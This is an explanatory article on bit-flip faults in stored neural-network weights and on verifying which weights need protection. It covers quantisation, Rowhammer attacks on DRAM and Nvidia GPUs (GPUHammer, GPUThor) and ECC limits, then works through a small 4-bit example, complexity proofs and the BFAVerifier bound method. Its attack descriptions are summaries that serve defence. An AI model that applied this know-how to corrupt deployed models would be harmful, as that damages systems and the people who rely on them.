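# Finding the vulnerable weights in a neural network and protecting only those

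## How stored weights are corrupted, and what it costs to protect them all

Selective weight protection is a defence against memory errors in neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they stay in memory while the network runs. Occasionally, an accident or an attack turns a stored 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0, which is called a bit flip. Most bit flips have no visible effect, but a handful in the wrong places can reduce a good image classifier to guessing. Selective protection means finding the weights whose corruption would do serious harm and adding an error check to those alone. It makes sense only if such weights are few and someone can find them reliably.

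### What a network stores

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, sums the products and adds a number called the bias. In every layer except the last, the neuron then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. If $x$ is the list of outputs from the previous layer, $W$ the table of weights and $b$ the list of biases, such a layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, and the last layer computes $Wx + b$. In a classifier, the last layer has one output per class, and the network picks the class with the highest output. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters.

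Training usually produces parameters as floating-point numbers of 16 or 32 bits. Quantisation replaces them with small integers, typically of 4 or 8 bits, to save memory and computation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, use a common symmetric scheme. Each layer has a step size

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{largest absolute value among the layer's weights and biases}}{2^{Q-1}-1}$$

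where $Q$ is the number of bits per parameter. Dividing a parameter by $\Delta$ and rounding gives the integer that goes into memory, and multiplying by $\Delta$ at run time recovers approximately the original value. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.7, the step size is 0.7/7 = 0.1, so a weight of −0.3 becomes the integer −3. This is everyday practice in embedded systems: Tesla's self-driving chip, Zhang and colleagues note, holds all its weights as 8-bit integers.

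The integers sit in memory in two's complement, the standard binary format for signed whole numbers. Every bit has a place value (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), and the number is the sum of the place values whose bits are 1. The top bit is the exception, because its place value is negative. In an 8-bit number it counts for −128, and it therefore acts as the sign bit. The integer 85 has the bits 01010101, since 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85. A flip of each bit in turn gives these results:

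| Place value of the flipped bit | 85 becomes | Size of the change, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 1 |
| 2 | 87 | 2 |
| 4 | 81 | 4 |
| 8 | 93 | 8 |
| 16 | 69 | 16 |
| 32 | 117 | 32 |
| 64 | 21 | 64 |
| −128 (sign bit) | −43 | 128 |

The last row is the opening example in Zhang and colleagues' paper, where a flip in an output-layer weight causes a misclassification. Flipping the sign bit moves the weight further than flipping the other seven bits together could (127 steps), and it turns evidence for a class into evidence against it, or the reverse. The largest parameter in the layer is by construction 127 steps from zero, so a single flip can shift a weight by at most about the size of that parameter.

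Floating-point weights have no comparable limit. A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, an exponent field that sets a power of two, and a fraction field that holds the digits. In the 16-bit format FP16, the number 0.5 has the exponent field 01110. Flipping the leading 0 of that field to 1 changes the stored number to 32,768. One term of that size can outweigh all the others in a neuron's sum, and the error then passes to later layers. Zhang and colleagues cite attack success rates of nearly 99% against unquantised networks, mostly achieved by changing exponent bits.

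Quantisation therefore removes the most extreme kind of flip. This makes it a partial defence, although for a while researchers treated it as a defence in its own right. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result in which 13 flips among 93 million bits reduced the accuracy of a quantised ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is chance level for a task with a thousand categories. The paper adds that fewer than ten flips can collapse Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with a billion parameters.

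### Where bit flips come from

Two kinds of memory matter here. DRAM is the main memory of computers and graphics processors. It holds each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks, so the hardware has to refresh every cell many times a second. SRAM is the smaller, faster memory on the processor chip.

Stored weights can be corrupted without an attack. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker AMD, lists the usual causes. Radiation can flip a bit, and one particle strike sometimes flips two or three neighbouring bits at once. Ageing memory cells lose their charge too early or stick at one value. Designers also knowingly introduce some errors by running SRAM at a low voltage to save energy.

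A flipped bit in a stored weight lasts longer than a passing error in a calculation, because the wrong weight affects every later output until it is rewritten. If the memory cell is stuck at one value, rewriting the weight does not correct the error.

Attackers can also cause faults deliberately. Rahaman and colleagues mention lasers, voltage glitches and electromagnetic interference, most of which require the attacker to be close to the device. An attacker can exploit Rowhammer, a weakness of DRAM that researchers described in 2014, without being nearby. Accessing one row of memory cells very frequently disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and can flip bits there. A program can thus alter another program's data on the same machine without permission to read or write it. This is an obvious worry for cloud AI services, where customers share hardware.

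Accidental and deliberate bit flips pose different problems for choosing which weights to protect. Radiation flips bits at random, and a random flip is probably harmless. An attacker who knows the network can search for the most damaging bits and target them, within the limits of the hardware. Zhang and colleagues stress that Rowhammer does not give an attacker full control over the number or position of the flips, so they assume by default that an attacker can corrupt only one parameter.

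### Rowhammer and AI models since 2025

Until recently, the evidence for Rowhammer attacks on neural networks came from ordinary computer memory, much of it the older DDR3 generation. At a security symposium in February 2025, Chen, Liu and colleagues reported successful attacks on the newer DDR4 memory in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*. They studied networks that a compiler had turned into stand-alone programs, and needed an average of 1.4 bit flips to reduce a network to random guessing. The flips changed the program code that carries out the network's computation rather than the weights, so even a perfect defence of the weights would not stop this attack. The team found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits per program in this code, and found them in quantised networks too.

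Chen and colleagues still described it as unclear whether the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), on which most large models run, was vulnerable. Within months, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that it could be, producing eight bit flips across four memory banks of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with a type of DRAM called GDDR6. A single flip in the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight cut the accuracy of each of the five image classifiers they attacked to below 1%, and in the worst case from 80% to 0.1%. They saw no flips on an RTX 3080, which also has GDDR6, or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different memory type, HBM. However, they tested few cards, because GPU memory is soldered in place and testing another chip means buying another card.

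Nvidia responded by urging customers to switch on error-correcting codes, which store extra bits that let the hardware repair a flipped one, according to The Hacker News (2025). This was sound advice at the time, because every flip Lin and colleagues had observed was a single-bit error, which such codes can repair.

In April 2026, three independent teams published stronger attacks on Nvidia cards, according to TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*. One attack averaged 129 flips per memory bank, 64 times the earlier rate. Beyond reducing a model's accuracy, the attackers could now gain read and write access to all of the host computer's memory. Accounts conflict on how well error correction worked against these attacks. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, wrote that it could slow such attacks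 but not stop them, while later coverage said it had blocked at least one of the three. Sims also noted that nobody had reported Rowhammer being used outside the laboratory.

That disagreement largely stopped mattering in August 2026, when the Toronto group behind GPUHammer published GPUThor. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes it as the first Rowhammer attack to defeat error correction on Nvidia GPUs. It works on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, all workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. On one of these, with error correction switched off, the researchers counted 377,000 flips per gigabyte. With it switched on, they could still take over the host computer, force the card to reset every two hours, or leave a wrong value in memory without triggering an alarm. The researchers say that a complete fix needs new hardware. Amir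 (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, observed that Nvidia had spent a year pointing to error correction as the answer. Nvidia's revised guidance, as OSG (2026) summarized it for the operators of its shared research computers, still recommends error correction but no longer treats it as a complete remedy. It now also recommends isolating the GPU from the host's memory and monitoring the error counts.

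Bit flips do occur in the GPU memory that holds weights, and researchers have now exceeded the limit of the standard hardware remedy. But the flips have been confirmed only on workstation cards, and an attacker has to run code on the same GPU as the victim. These results don't show that attackers are corrupting deployed models today.

### Detecting a flip and repairing it

Every method of protecting stored data keeps extra information alongside it. A small amount is enough to detect a change, but correcting it takes more.

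A checksum is a short value that the system computes from the data, stores, and computes again later. If the two values differ, something has changed. The simplest checksum is the sum of a group of weights. It catches any single bit flip, but two flips can cancel. For example, if an 85 in the group turns into 84 and a 12 turns into 13, the sum stays the same.

A cryptographic hash makes corruption far harder to hide than a sum does. SHA-256, a widely used hash, condenses an input of any length into 256 bits, and changing one input bit scrambles the output so thoroughly that such cancellation is implausible. The scrambling takes many rounds of computation, which makes a hash slower than a sum.

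Both methods only detect errors. A mismatch shows that some weight in the group is wrong, but not which one or what its original value was. To repair the damage, the system needs a spare copy of the weights. *ModelShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a defence that hashes the weights of each layer, reloads the correct parameters after a mismatch. A copy on disk takes up no working memory, but a vehicle in traffic may not have time to load it. A copy in memory is quicker to reach but doubles the storage. Two copies alone can also only detect an error, because when they disagree there is no way to tell which is right. A third copy allows the system to correct the error by majority vote, but requires three times the original storage.

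An error-correcting code (ECC) repairs errors without a full copy of the data. It builds on the parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of 1s in a group even. A single flip makes the number odd, which reveals an error but not its position. To locate the error, an ECC uses several parity bits, each checking a different selection of positions. A flipped bit causes exactly those checks that cover it to fail. If every position has its own combination of checks, the pattern of failures identifies the bit, which can then be flipped back. Seven parity bits are enough for 64 data bits, because seven checks can form 128 patterns and the code needs only 72 (one for each of the 64 data bits and 7 parity bits, and one for "no error").

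An eighth check bit, covering everything, gives the most common code in computer memory, SECDED, for "single error correction, double error detection". The 64 data bits and their 8 check bits together form one codeword. What happens next depends on how many bits of the codeword have flipped:

- **One flip.** The overall check fails and the other seven point to the position. The hardware repairs the bit.
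- **Two flips.** The overall check passes, because two flips cancel in a parity count, but some of the other seven fail. The hardware can tell that the codeword is wrong and cannot tell where.
- **Three flips.** The overall check fails, just as it does for one flip. The remaining checks may then point to an innocent bit, and the "repair" adds a further error without raising any alarm.

The GPUThor measurements follow this pattern. With ECC on, The Next Web reports, the researchers recorded 387 double-bit errors that the hardware detected but could not fix, and two triple-bit errors that it silently turned into wrong values. A single-error-correcting code did stop the attacks of 2025, so Rahaman and colleagues go too far when they write that ECC fails against adversarial flips. ECC's protection depends on how many flips an attacker can force into one codeword, and on some cards that number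 has gone up.

### The price of covering every weight

Conventional SECDED adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, which increases storage by 12.5%, the figure Mubarik and colleagues use as their baseline. A language model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters occupies 16 gigabytes, so its check bits would take up another 2 gigabytes. The circuits that compute and verify the bits also take up chip area and use energy. A SECDED code over 256 data bits needs only 10 check bits, an increase of less than 4%, but it can correct only one flip in those 256 bits, while the shorter code can correct one in each 64. Lin and colleagues report that switching on Nvidia's ECC on the A6000 takes up 6.25% of the memory and reduces speed by up to 10%.

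A hash takes almost no storage, but computing it takes a lot of time. Bits can flip at any moment, so a check at start-up does little against a later attack, and the system has to verify the weights again for each answer. Guo and colleagues report that verifying all the weights in real time can slow a network down by up to 7 times. They measured three small image classifiers on a GPU, with one image as input. For ResNet-20, the smallest, the answer took 17.1 milliseconds and the SHA-256 check of all weights took another 28.7. For MobileNetV2, the answer took 19.5 milliseconds and the check 74.3. For VGG-11, whose largest layer has 2.4 million weights, the answer took 21.0 milliseconds and the check 164.2, nearly eight times as long.

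These overheads come from the obvious method and can be reduced. Guo and colleagues brought the overhead for the same three networks below 2% by using a faster, non-cryptographic hash and making better use of the GPU's parallel hardware. Any savings claimed for selective protection should be measured against that figure, not the slowdown of 7 times. Selective protection is easier to justify on a small embedded processor, which may have no ECC and no idle parallel units to absorb the hashing. It is also easier to justify in a system that must repair a weight immediately, where a low-overhead detector helps little.

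### Most flips change nothing

Full coverage puts the same effort into protecting every bit, but some bits matter far more than others. Zhang and colleagues give an example small enough to check completely. Their 4-bit network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and eight weights, with all biases set to zero. For the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons give 0 and 1 and the outputs are 0 and −0.14, so the network chooses the first class. The weight from the second hidden neuron to the second output is the integer −1, stored as 1111. Flipping its sign bit changes it to 7, which raises the second output from −0.14 to 1, and the network chooses the second class. Flipping any other bit in this weight gives −2, −3 or −5, so the second output stays negative and the network still chooses the first class.

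Zhang and colleagues follow only this one weight, but the remaining cases can be worked out by hand. For the input (1, 1), exactly two of the 32 possible single-bit flips in the eight weights change the chosen class: the one just described, and the sign bit of the weight from the second hidden neuron to the first output. The first hidden neuron is at zero, and no single flip in its incoming weights can lift it above zero, so all 16 bits of the weights into and out of that neuron are harmless. Flips in the weights into the second hidden neuron leave its value between 0.2 and 1.4, and no value in that range changes the class. For the input (−1, −1), no single flip changes the class.

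Networks of realistic size appear to be similarly uneven. Mubarik and colleagues flipped a chosen low-order fraction bit in every number in the data they targeted, mostly intermediate results rather than weights, across 16 models. Output quality changed by less than 1%. In contrast, flipping 13 of ResNet-18's 93 million bits ruined it. The remaining bits may not all be safe, since the attackers stopped searching once they had found enough, but an error check on a randomly chosen weight would almost certainly have missed all 13.

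## Stating what must not break and which faults to allow for

Whether a weight is vulnerable depends on what the network must keep doing and how much corruption it must tolerate. Different choices give different lists of vulnerable weights for the same network, so an engineer has to make both choices before searching.

### The property and the fault budget

A property consists of a condition on the input, φ, and a condition on the output, ψ. It holds if every input that meets φ leads to an output that meets ψ. For an image classifier, φ might be that the image differs only slightly from a given one, and ψ that the network chooses a particular class. Zhang and colleagues point out that this form also covers safety rules, fairness requirements and the absence of backdoors (hidden triggers that force a particular output).

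The output condition also has to specify which class wins when two get the same score, because this can determine whether a fault counts as harmful. Zhang and colleagues pick the lower-numbered class.

The fault budget is a pair of numbers: at most $m$ corrupted parameters, with at most $n$ flipped bits in each. An attack vector is one particular fault within that budget, written as a list of the corrupted parameters and the flipped bit positions in each. Despite the name, it describes accidents equally well. If $N$ is the network and $N^{\rho}$ the same network after the attack vector $\rho$, then the network tolerates the budget when

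$$\varphi(x) \Rightarrow \psi(N^{\rho}(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every attack vector } \rho.$$

With $m = n = 0$, this is the ordinary question of whether the intact network has the property. It must have the property for selective protection to make sense, since an error check on a network that lacks it only preserves that flaw.

The hardware should determine the fault budget. Zhang and colleagues try $n$ = 1, 2 and 4 but allow only one corrupted parameter ($m = 1$), since flipping several chosen bits takes a long time and rarely works. Radiation can violate that assumption. A particle strike that flips two neighbouring bits fits $m = 1$, $n = 2$ if both bits belong to the same parameter, but it needs $m = 2$ if they belong to different ones. Recent attacks on graphics cards make the assumption even less realistic. At GPUThor's rate of 377,000 flips per gigabyte, spread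 evenly, a network of 26,620 one-byte parameters would contain nine or ten flips. The attacker could not choose their positions freely, but $m = 1$ would be hard to justify on such a card.

### The vulnerable set and the reported list

Let $V$ be the set of all vulnerable parameters. For $m = 1$, a parameter belongs to $V$ if flipping at most $n$ of its bits, with everything else intact, breaks the property for at least one input that meets φ.

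Larger budgets need a more careful definition, because a harmful flip usually stays harmful when combined with an irrelevant one, and that should not put the irrelevant parameter in $V$. A parameter therefore belongs to $V$ if some attack vector that includes it breaks the property, but would no longer break it if that parameter alone returned to its original value.

Let $S$ be the list of parameters that an analysis reports. $S$ is sound if it contains all of $V$, and tight if it contains few other parameters. If $S$ is sound and the system repairs every corruption in it, no fault within the budget can break the property. To see why, suppose a harmful fault lies entirely outside $S$. Restore its parameters one at a time, as long as the property stays broken. This must stop before the last parameter, because the intact network has the property. Every parameter still corrupted then meets the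 definition of $V$ and so belongs to $S$, which contradicts the assumption that the fault lies outside $S$.

If the system can detect corruption but not repair it, it can guarantee only that either the property holds or an alarm goes off. With or without repair, the guarantee covers only the stated inputs, the stated budget and the stored parameters. It does not cover attacks on the program code that runs the network, such as the one on compiled models. Corruption inside $S$ does not count towards $m$, provided the protection can handle it.

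An analysis can miss a vulnerable weight or raise a false alarm by listing a harmless one. A false alarm uses a few extra check bits and a little time, but even one missed weight voids the guarantee. An analysis could avoid misses by listing every parameter, or avoid false alarms by listing none. Zhang and colleagues aim for a sound list, one that misses no vulnerable weights, with fairly few false alarms. They mention 0.01% of a network's parameters as an example of what might need protection.

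### Eight weights, checked by hand

The 4-bit example network from the previous section is small enough to find $V$ exactly. Call its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, its hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$, and its outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$. With the step sizes 1/10 and 1/7 written out and the zero biases left out, it computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{w_1x_1 + w_2x_2}{10}\right), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{w_3x_1 + w_4x_2}{10}\right),$$

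$$y_1 = \tfrac{w_5h_1 + w_6h_2}{7}, \quad y_2 = \tfrac{w_7h_1 + w_8h_2}{7}.$$

Here are all 32 single-bit flips:

| Weight | Connection | Integer | Stored bits | Flip 1 | Flip 2 | Flip 4 | Flip −8 (sign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | $x_1$ to $h_1$ | −7 | 1001 | −8 | −5 | −3 | 1 |
| $w_2$ | $x_2$ to $h_1$ | −3 | 1101 | −4 | −1 | −7 | 5 |
| $w_3$ | $x_1$ to $h_2$ | 3 | 0011 | 2 | 1 | 7 | −5 |
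| $w_4$ | $x_2$ to $h_2$ | 7 | 0111 | 6 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| $w_5$ | $h_1$ to $y_1$ | −7 | 1001 | −8 | −5 | −3 | 1 |
| $w_6$ | $h_2$ to $y_1$ | 0 | 0000 | 1 | 2 | 4 | **−8** |
| $w_7$ | $h_1$ to $y_2$ | 6 | 0110 | 7 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| $w_8$ | $h_2$ to $y_2$ | −1 | 1111 | −2 | −3 | −5 | **7** |

Suppose the property is "at input (1, 1), the network chooses class 1" and the budget is $m = n = 1$. As before, only two of the 32 flips (in bold) change the class. They are the sign flips of the output weights on $h_2$, the only active hidden neuron, so $V$ consists of two of the eight weights, $w_6$ and $w_8$.

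The list {$w_6$, $w_7$, $w_8$} is sound, with one false alarm, $w_7$. The list {$w_8$} has no false alarms but misses $w_6$. If all 32 bits are equally likely to flip by accident, protecting $w_8$ alone halves the risk, from 2 in 32 to 1 in 32. But it doesn't stop an attacker who can choose the bit, because they can still flip the vulnerable one in $w_6$.

### Faults that are harmless one at a time

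Small changes to the requirement change $V$, even in this tiny network:

| Inputs covered | $m$ | $n$ | Vulnerable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | $w_6$, $w_8$ |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | $w_1$, $w_6$, $w_8$ |
| All inputs with $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0.75 and 1.25 | 1 | 1 | $w_2$, $w_6$, $w_8$ |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_6$, $w_8$ |

Allowing two flips in one weight adds $w_1$ to the vulnerable weights. Flipping its sign bit and the bit worth 4 turns −7 into 5, which is just enough to activate $h_1$. Then $y_1 = -0.2$ and $y_2 \approx 0.03$, so the network predicts class 2.

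Widening the region instead adds $w_2$ to the vulnerable weights. The intact network chooses class 1 everywhere in the wider region. With the sign bit of $w_2$ flipped, it still chooses class 1 at (1, 1), but at (0.75, 1.25) the outputs become −0.1 and about −0.07, so it chooses class 2. Testing only the centre of the region would have missed this error.

Any list that comes from testing weights one at a time has a more basic limit. It can miss weights that cause harm only when they are corrupted together. At (1, 1), flipping the sign bit of $w_1$ alone is harmless, and so is flipping that of $w_2$ alone. Flipping both changes the weights to 1 and 5, which gives $h_1 = 0.6$, $y_1 = -0.6$ and $y_2 \approx 0.37$, so the network outputs class 2. Protecting $w_6$ and $w_8$, the complete list for single faults, does not prevent this.

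There are 448 ways to flip one bit in each of two weights, and 57 of them change the class. Of these, 55 include one of the two flips that are already harmful alone. The other two combine flips that are harmless alone, pairing the sign bit of $w_2$ with either the sign bit of $w_1$ or the bit worth 4 in $w_1$.

Protecting all four vulnerable weights would work, but it is more than necessary. Both new faults require $w_1$ and $w_2$ to change together, so protecting either $w_1$ or $w_2$ in addition to {$w_6$, $w_8$} is enough. $V$ is always the smallest list that gives the guarantee for single faults, but a smaller list may be enough for joint faults, and there may be several equally good ones.

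Four of the 448 double faults, all in $w_3$ and $w_4$, switch off $h_2$ and leave both outputs at zero. Class 1 wins the tie because it has the lower number. If the specification treated a tie as a failure, $w_3$ and $w_4$ would also be vulnerable at $m = 2$.

### How quickly the cases multiply

For a network with $K$ parameters of $Q$ bits each, Zhang and colleagues give the number of attack vectors as

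$$\binom{K}{m} \times \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{Q}{i}\right)^{m}.$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose the corrupted parameters, and the second counts the ways to flip between one and $n$ bits in each. One of their networks, a small classifier of handwritten digits, has 26,620 parameters. With 8 bits per parameter, the formula gives:

| Corrupted parameters ($m$) | Flipped bits in each ($n$) | Number of cases |
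|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 212,960 |
| 1 | up to 2 | 958,320 |
| 1 | up to 4 | 4,312,440 |
| 2 | 1 | about 22.7 billion |
| 2 | up to 2 | about 459 billion |
| 3 | 1 | about 1.6 quadrillion |

Raising $n$ adds far fewer cases than raising $m$. Going from one flipped bit to four multiplies the number of cases by about 20, while going from one corrupted parameter to two multiplies it by more than 100,000.

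Checking every single flip and pair may be practical if the property concerns a single input, because each case then takes one run of the network, or roughly 26,620 multiplications. A computer can try all the single flips very quickly. The 22.7 billion pairs need about 600 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can probably do within hours. But brute force does not scale to much larger networks. The largest digit classifier in the same study has about 6 million parameters, so there are 1.2 quadrillion pairs, and each takes more than 200 times as much work.

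For a region of inputs, brute force fails even for single flips, because nobody can run the network on every input in the region. An analysis has to cover many inputs in one calculation, and preferably many attack vectors too. Zhang and colleagues do this only for $m = 1$ and leave pairs to future work. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is already a serious obstacle at these sizes. They describe this growth from single faults to pairs as exponential, but strictly the growth is exponential only as $m$ itself rises.

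### How hard an exact answer is

Zhang and colleagues prove that verifying a property under a fault budget is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

A solution here is a counterexample, which consists of an input and an attack vector. Anyone who has one can check it by flipping the bits, running the network and seeing the property fail. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a harmful fault exists, and deciding whether the network is safe from all such faults is co-NP-complete. A vulnerability therefore always has a short proof, but there may be no short proof that a network is safe.

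To show that the problem is hard, Zhang and colleagues reduce ordinary verification, without faults, to verification with faults. They place several copies of a network side by side and require only that at least one copy have the property. If there are more copies than the attacker can corrupt, at least one always works as before, so verifying the copies with faults amounts to verifying the original network without them. The printed proof uses $n + 1$ copies, which is enough for the default of one corrupted parameter but too few when the number of corrupted parameters, $m$, exceeds $n$, because each can spoil a different copy. Using $m + 1$ copies fixes the proof.

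So the difficulty comes from the region of inputs. With a single input and a fixed $m$, the number of cases grows only polynomially with the size of the network. NP-completeness also describes only the worst case, and exact solvers can solve the problem for many small networks.

Storing the weights as small integers does not make verification fundamentally easier. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that verifying quantised networks at a fixed precision is NP-complete, as it is for networks with exact rational weights.

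Weights can also drift continuously, as in analog chips, where every weight is slightly off. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lets each weight take any value in an interval and asks whether some choice of weights and input leads to an unsafe output. He proves that this question is complete for ∃ℝ (the "existential theory of the reals"), the class of problems that can be reduced to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP, and researchers generally believe it is larger.

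The reason lies in the multiplication. When the weights are fixed, a neuron multiplies unknown values by known numbers, so its sum is linear. When a weight is unknown too, the neuron multiplies two unknowns. Wurm uses this to build a network that encodes a system of equations:

1. The input is the constant 1, so a connection with weight $a$ produces a node whose value is $a$. Every unknown in the system becomes a node in this way.
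2. An equation such as $a + b = c$ becomes a condition on the outputs.
3. An equation such as $a \cdot b = 1$ needs an extra weight $q$ that the network uses on two connections. One of them multiplies $q$ by 1 and so exposes its value, and the other multiplies $q$ by $a$. The output condition then requires the exposed value to equal $b$ and the product to equal 1.

Solving equations of only these two types, with the unknowns confined to intervals, is as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ. The construction works without ReLU, although verifying such a ReLU-free network when its weights are exact is a linear program, which is easy to solve. Tighter manufacturing tolerances do not make verification easier, because the result still holds for intervals that shrink as the network grows.

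Using one weight on two connections is realistic, because convolutional layers, which are common in image classifiers, apply the same few weights across the whole image. One corrupted number in memory therefore takes effect in many places. Wurm does not know whether the problem remains as hard when each weight serves only one connection. He also leaves open the case in which only one weight is uncertain.

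Bit flips in quantised networks remain as hard as Zhang and colleagues found. An 8-bit weight with one flipped bit has only eight possible values, so a counterexample can name one of them, and the problem stays in NP. The theorem matters for extending exact methods to continuous drift. The usual exact method is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a search over linear constraints in which some variables are whole numbers. Wurm shows that no MILP encoding of reasonable size can capture the continuous problem unless ∃ℝ equals NP, though approximate bounds are still possible. His result is best treated as provisional for now, because the paper is a preprint from 25 September 2026 and he discloses that he used a language model to draft arguments, though he says he checked every proof himself.

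### Choosing the property

The narrowest choice is to protect the decision on a single input. Brute force then gives an exact answer, as in the 4-bit network, but we learn little from it about other inputs. At (−1, −1), no single bit flip changes that network's decision, so a list of vulnerable weights based on this input alone would be empty.

A region around an input is more useful than a single input, because real inputs never repeat exactly. For each digit classifier, Zhang and colleagues picked 20 images at random and allowed every pixel to vary by 0, 2 or 4 (presumably brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255). They used only regions where the intact network gave the same answer throughout. Twenty small regions cover a tiny part of the inputs a classifier will receive. Covering more requires combining the lists from many regions, which makes the final list longer.

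Some systems come with rules that apply to a whole class of situations. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that chooses between "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. One rule requires a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The input condition is a range for each measured quantity and doesn't refer to recorded examples. Where such a rule exists, it is probably the best starting point, since it describes the behavior people care about.

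The rule first has to be provable for the intact network. Zhang and colleagues could prove few of the ten rules for the original ACAS Xu networks with their basic analysis, so they switched to retrained versions. They tested 45 of these on all ten rules and kept 55 combinations of network and rule. The required advice also varies between networks. When an aircraft is directly ahead and closing in, eight networks have to advise a weak left turn and nine others a weak right turn. The analysis therefore shows whether a fault can change a network's advice, but not whether the advice was good.

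A requirement on average accuracy, the most common measure in attack research, allows a fault to cause errors on a few inputs as long as accuracy over the whole test set stays high enough. Suppose the 4-bit network only has to classify at least one of the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as it did before. Then no single flip is harmful and $V$ is empty, even though a flip in either $w_6$ or $w_8$ can change the classification of (1, 1). An accuracy requirement suits a photo-sorting service better than a collision-avoidance system, where an error on a rare input may matter most.

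Accuracy is easy to measure. For the classifier with 26,620 parameters, testing every single-bit flip on 10,000 images takes about 2.1 billion runs, which is feasible for a network of this size. The resulting list of harmful flips is exact for those 10,000 images, but it does not guarantee anything about other images.

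## Computing a list proven to contain every vulnerable weight

Zhang and colleagues developed BFAVerifier (BFA stands for "bit-flip attack") to cover a whole region of inputs at once. For each parameter, it tries to prove that no allowed corruption of that parameter can break the property anywhere in the region. If it can't, it marks the parameter "unknown" and adds it to the reported list $S$, which a slower second stage can then examine with MILP.

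A parameter is labeled "unknown" when the proof fails, which can happen even if the parameter is harmless. Tighter bounds in the proof leave fewer harmless parameters on the list, so most of the method is devoted to tightening the bounds.

### Bounds for a network without faults

BFAVerifier extends DeepPoly, a reachability analysis for networks with fixed weights that Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). DeepPoly treats each neuron as two steps, the weighted sum $z$ and the ReLU output $h$. For each step, it computes a linear expression that never exceeds the true value, another that never falls below it, and the numeric lower and upper bounds they imply.

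The weighted sum is already linear, so both expressions equal the sum itself. ReLU is harder, because its graph has a bend at zero. If $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, there are three cases:

- If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is always active and $h = z$.
- If $u \le 0$, the neuron is always off and $h = 0$.
- If $l < 0 < u$, DeepPoly encloses the bent graph in a triangle. The upper edge is the straight line $h \le u(z-l)/(u-l)$. The lower edge is $h \ge \lambda z$, where $\lambda$ is either 0 or 1, whichever makes the triangle smaller.

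The triangle contains every value the neuron can take, along with many it cannot. This enlargement is called the ReLU relaxation.

DeepPoly turns the expressions into numbers by substituting backwards. It replaces each neuron in an expression with that neuron's own bound in terms of the previous layer, choosing the lower or upper bound according to the sign of the coefficient, until only the inputs remain. The input ranges then give the expression's lowest and highest values. Substitution takes longer than passing ranges from layer to layer, but it lets terms cancel. Suppose two neurons both equal $x$, which is between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. Ranges alone would put the result between −1 and 1, whereas substitution gives $x - x = 0$.

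To prove that a class has the highest output throughout a region, the analysis computes a lower bound on the margin, which is the output of that class minus the output of another class. The proof succeeds if the bound is positive for every other class.

Here is a made-up network small enough to follow by hand. It has one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and one hidden neuron $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x - 1)$, and its margin is $d = 1.1 + wh$ with $w = 0.85$. The sum $z = 3x - 1$ runs from −1 to 2, so the third case applies. The triangle has an area of 1.5 with $\lambda = 1$ and 3 with $\lambda = 0$, so DeepPoly uses $h \ge z$. Substituting gives

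$$d \ge 1.1 + 0.85(3x - 1) = 0.25 + 2.55x \ge 0.25,$$

which proves the property. The true minimum is 1.1, so the bound is loose but sufficient.

### One run for every possible flip

Zhang and colleagues' baseline accounts for faults in the obvious way, by flipping the bits for each attack vector and running DeepPoly on the altered network. For the classifier with 26,620 8-bit parameters and up to four flips in one of them, this requires 4.3 million runs for a single region.

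Suppose memory holds the small network's $w$ as the integer 85 with a step size of 0.01. DeepPoly proves the property for seven of the eight single-bit flips tabulated earlier for 85. The proof fails for the flip to 117 because the bound becomes $1.1 + 1.17(3x - 1)$, which is −0.07 at $x = 0$.

This is a false alarm. The neuron's output is never negative, so a larger positive weight can only increase the margin. The proof fails because the lower edge of the triangle reaches −1 at a point where the true output is 0. The proof would have succeeded with $\lambda = 0$, but DeepPoly chooses $\lambda$ by area, regardless of the property being proved.

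### One interval in place of many flips

Zhang and colleagues replace the parameter with an interval that contains all its possible flipped values, and analyse the whole interval at once. Their extension of DeepPoly is called SymPoly because the parameter becomes a symbol with a range instead of a fixed number.

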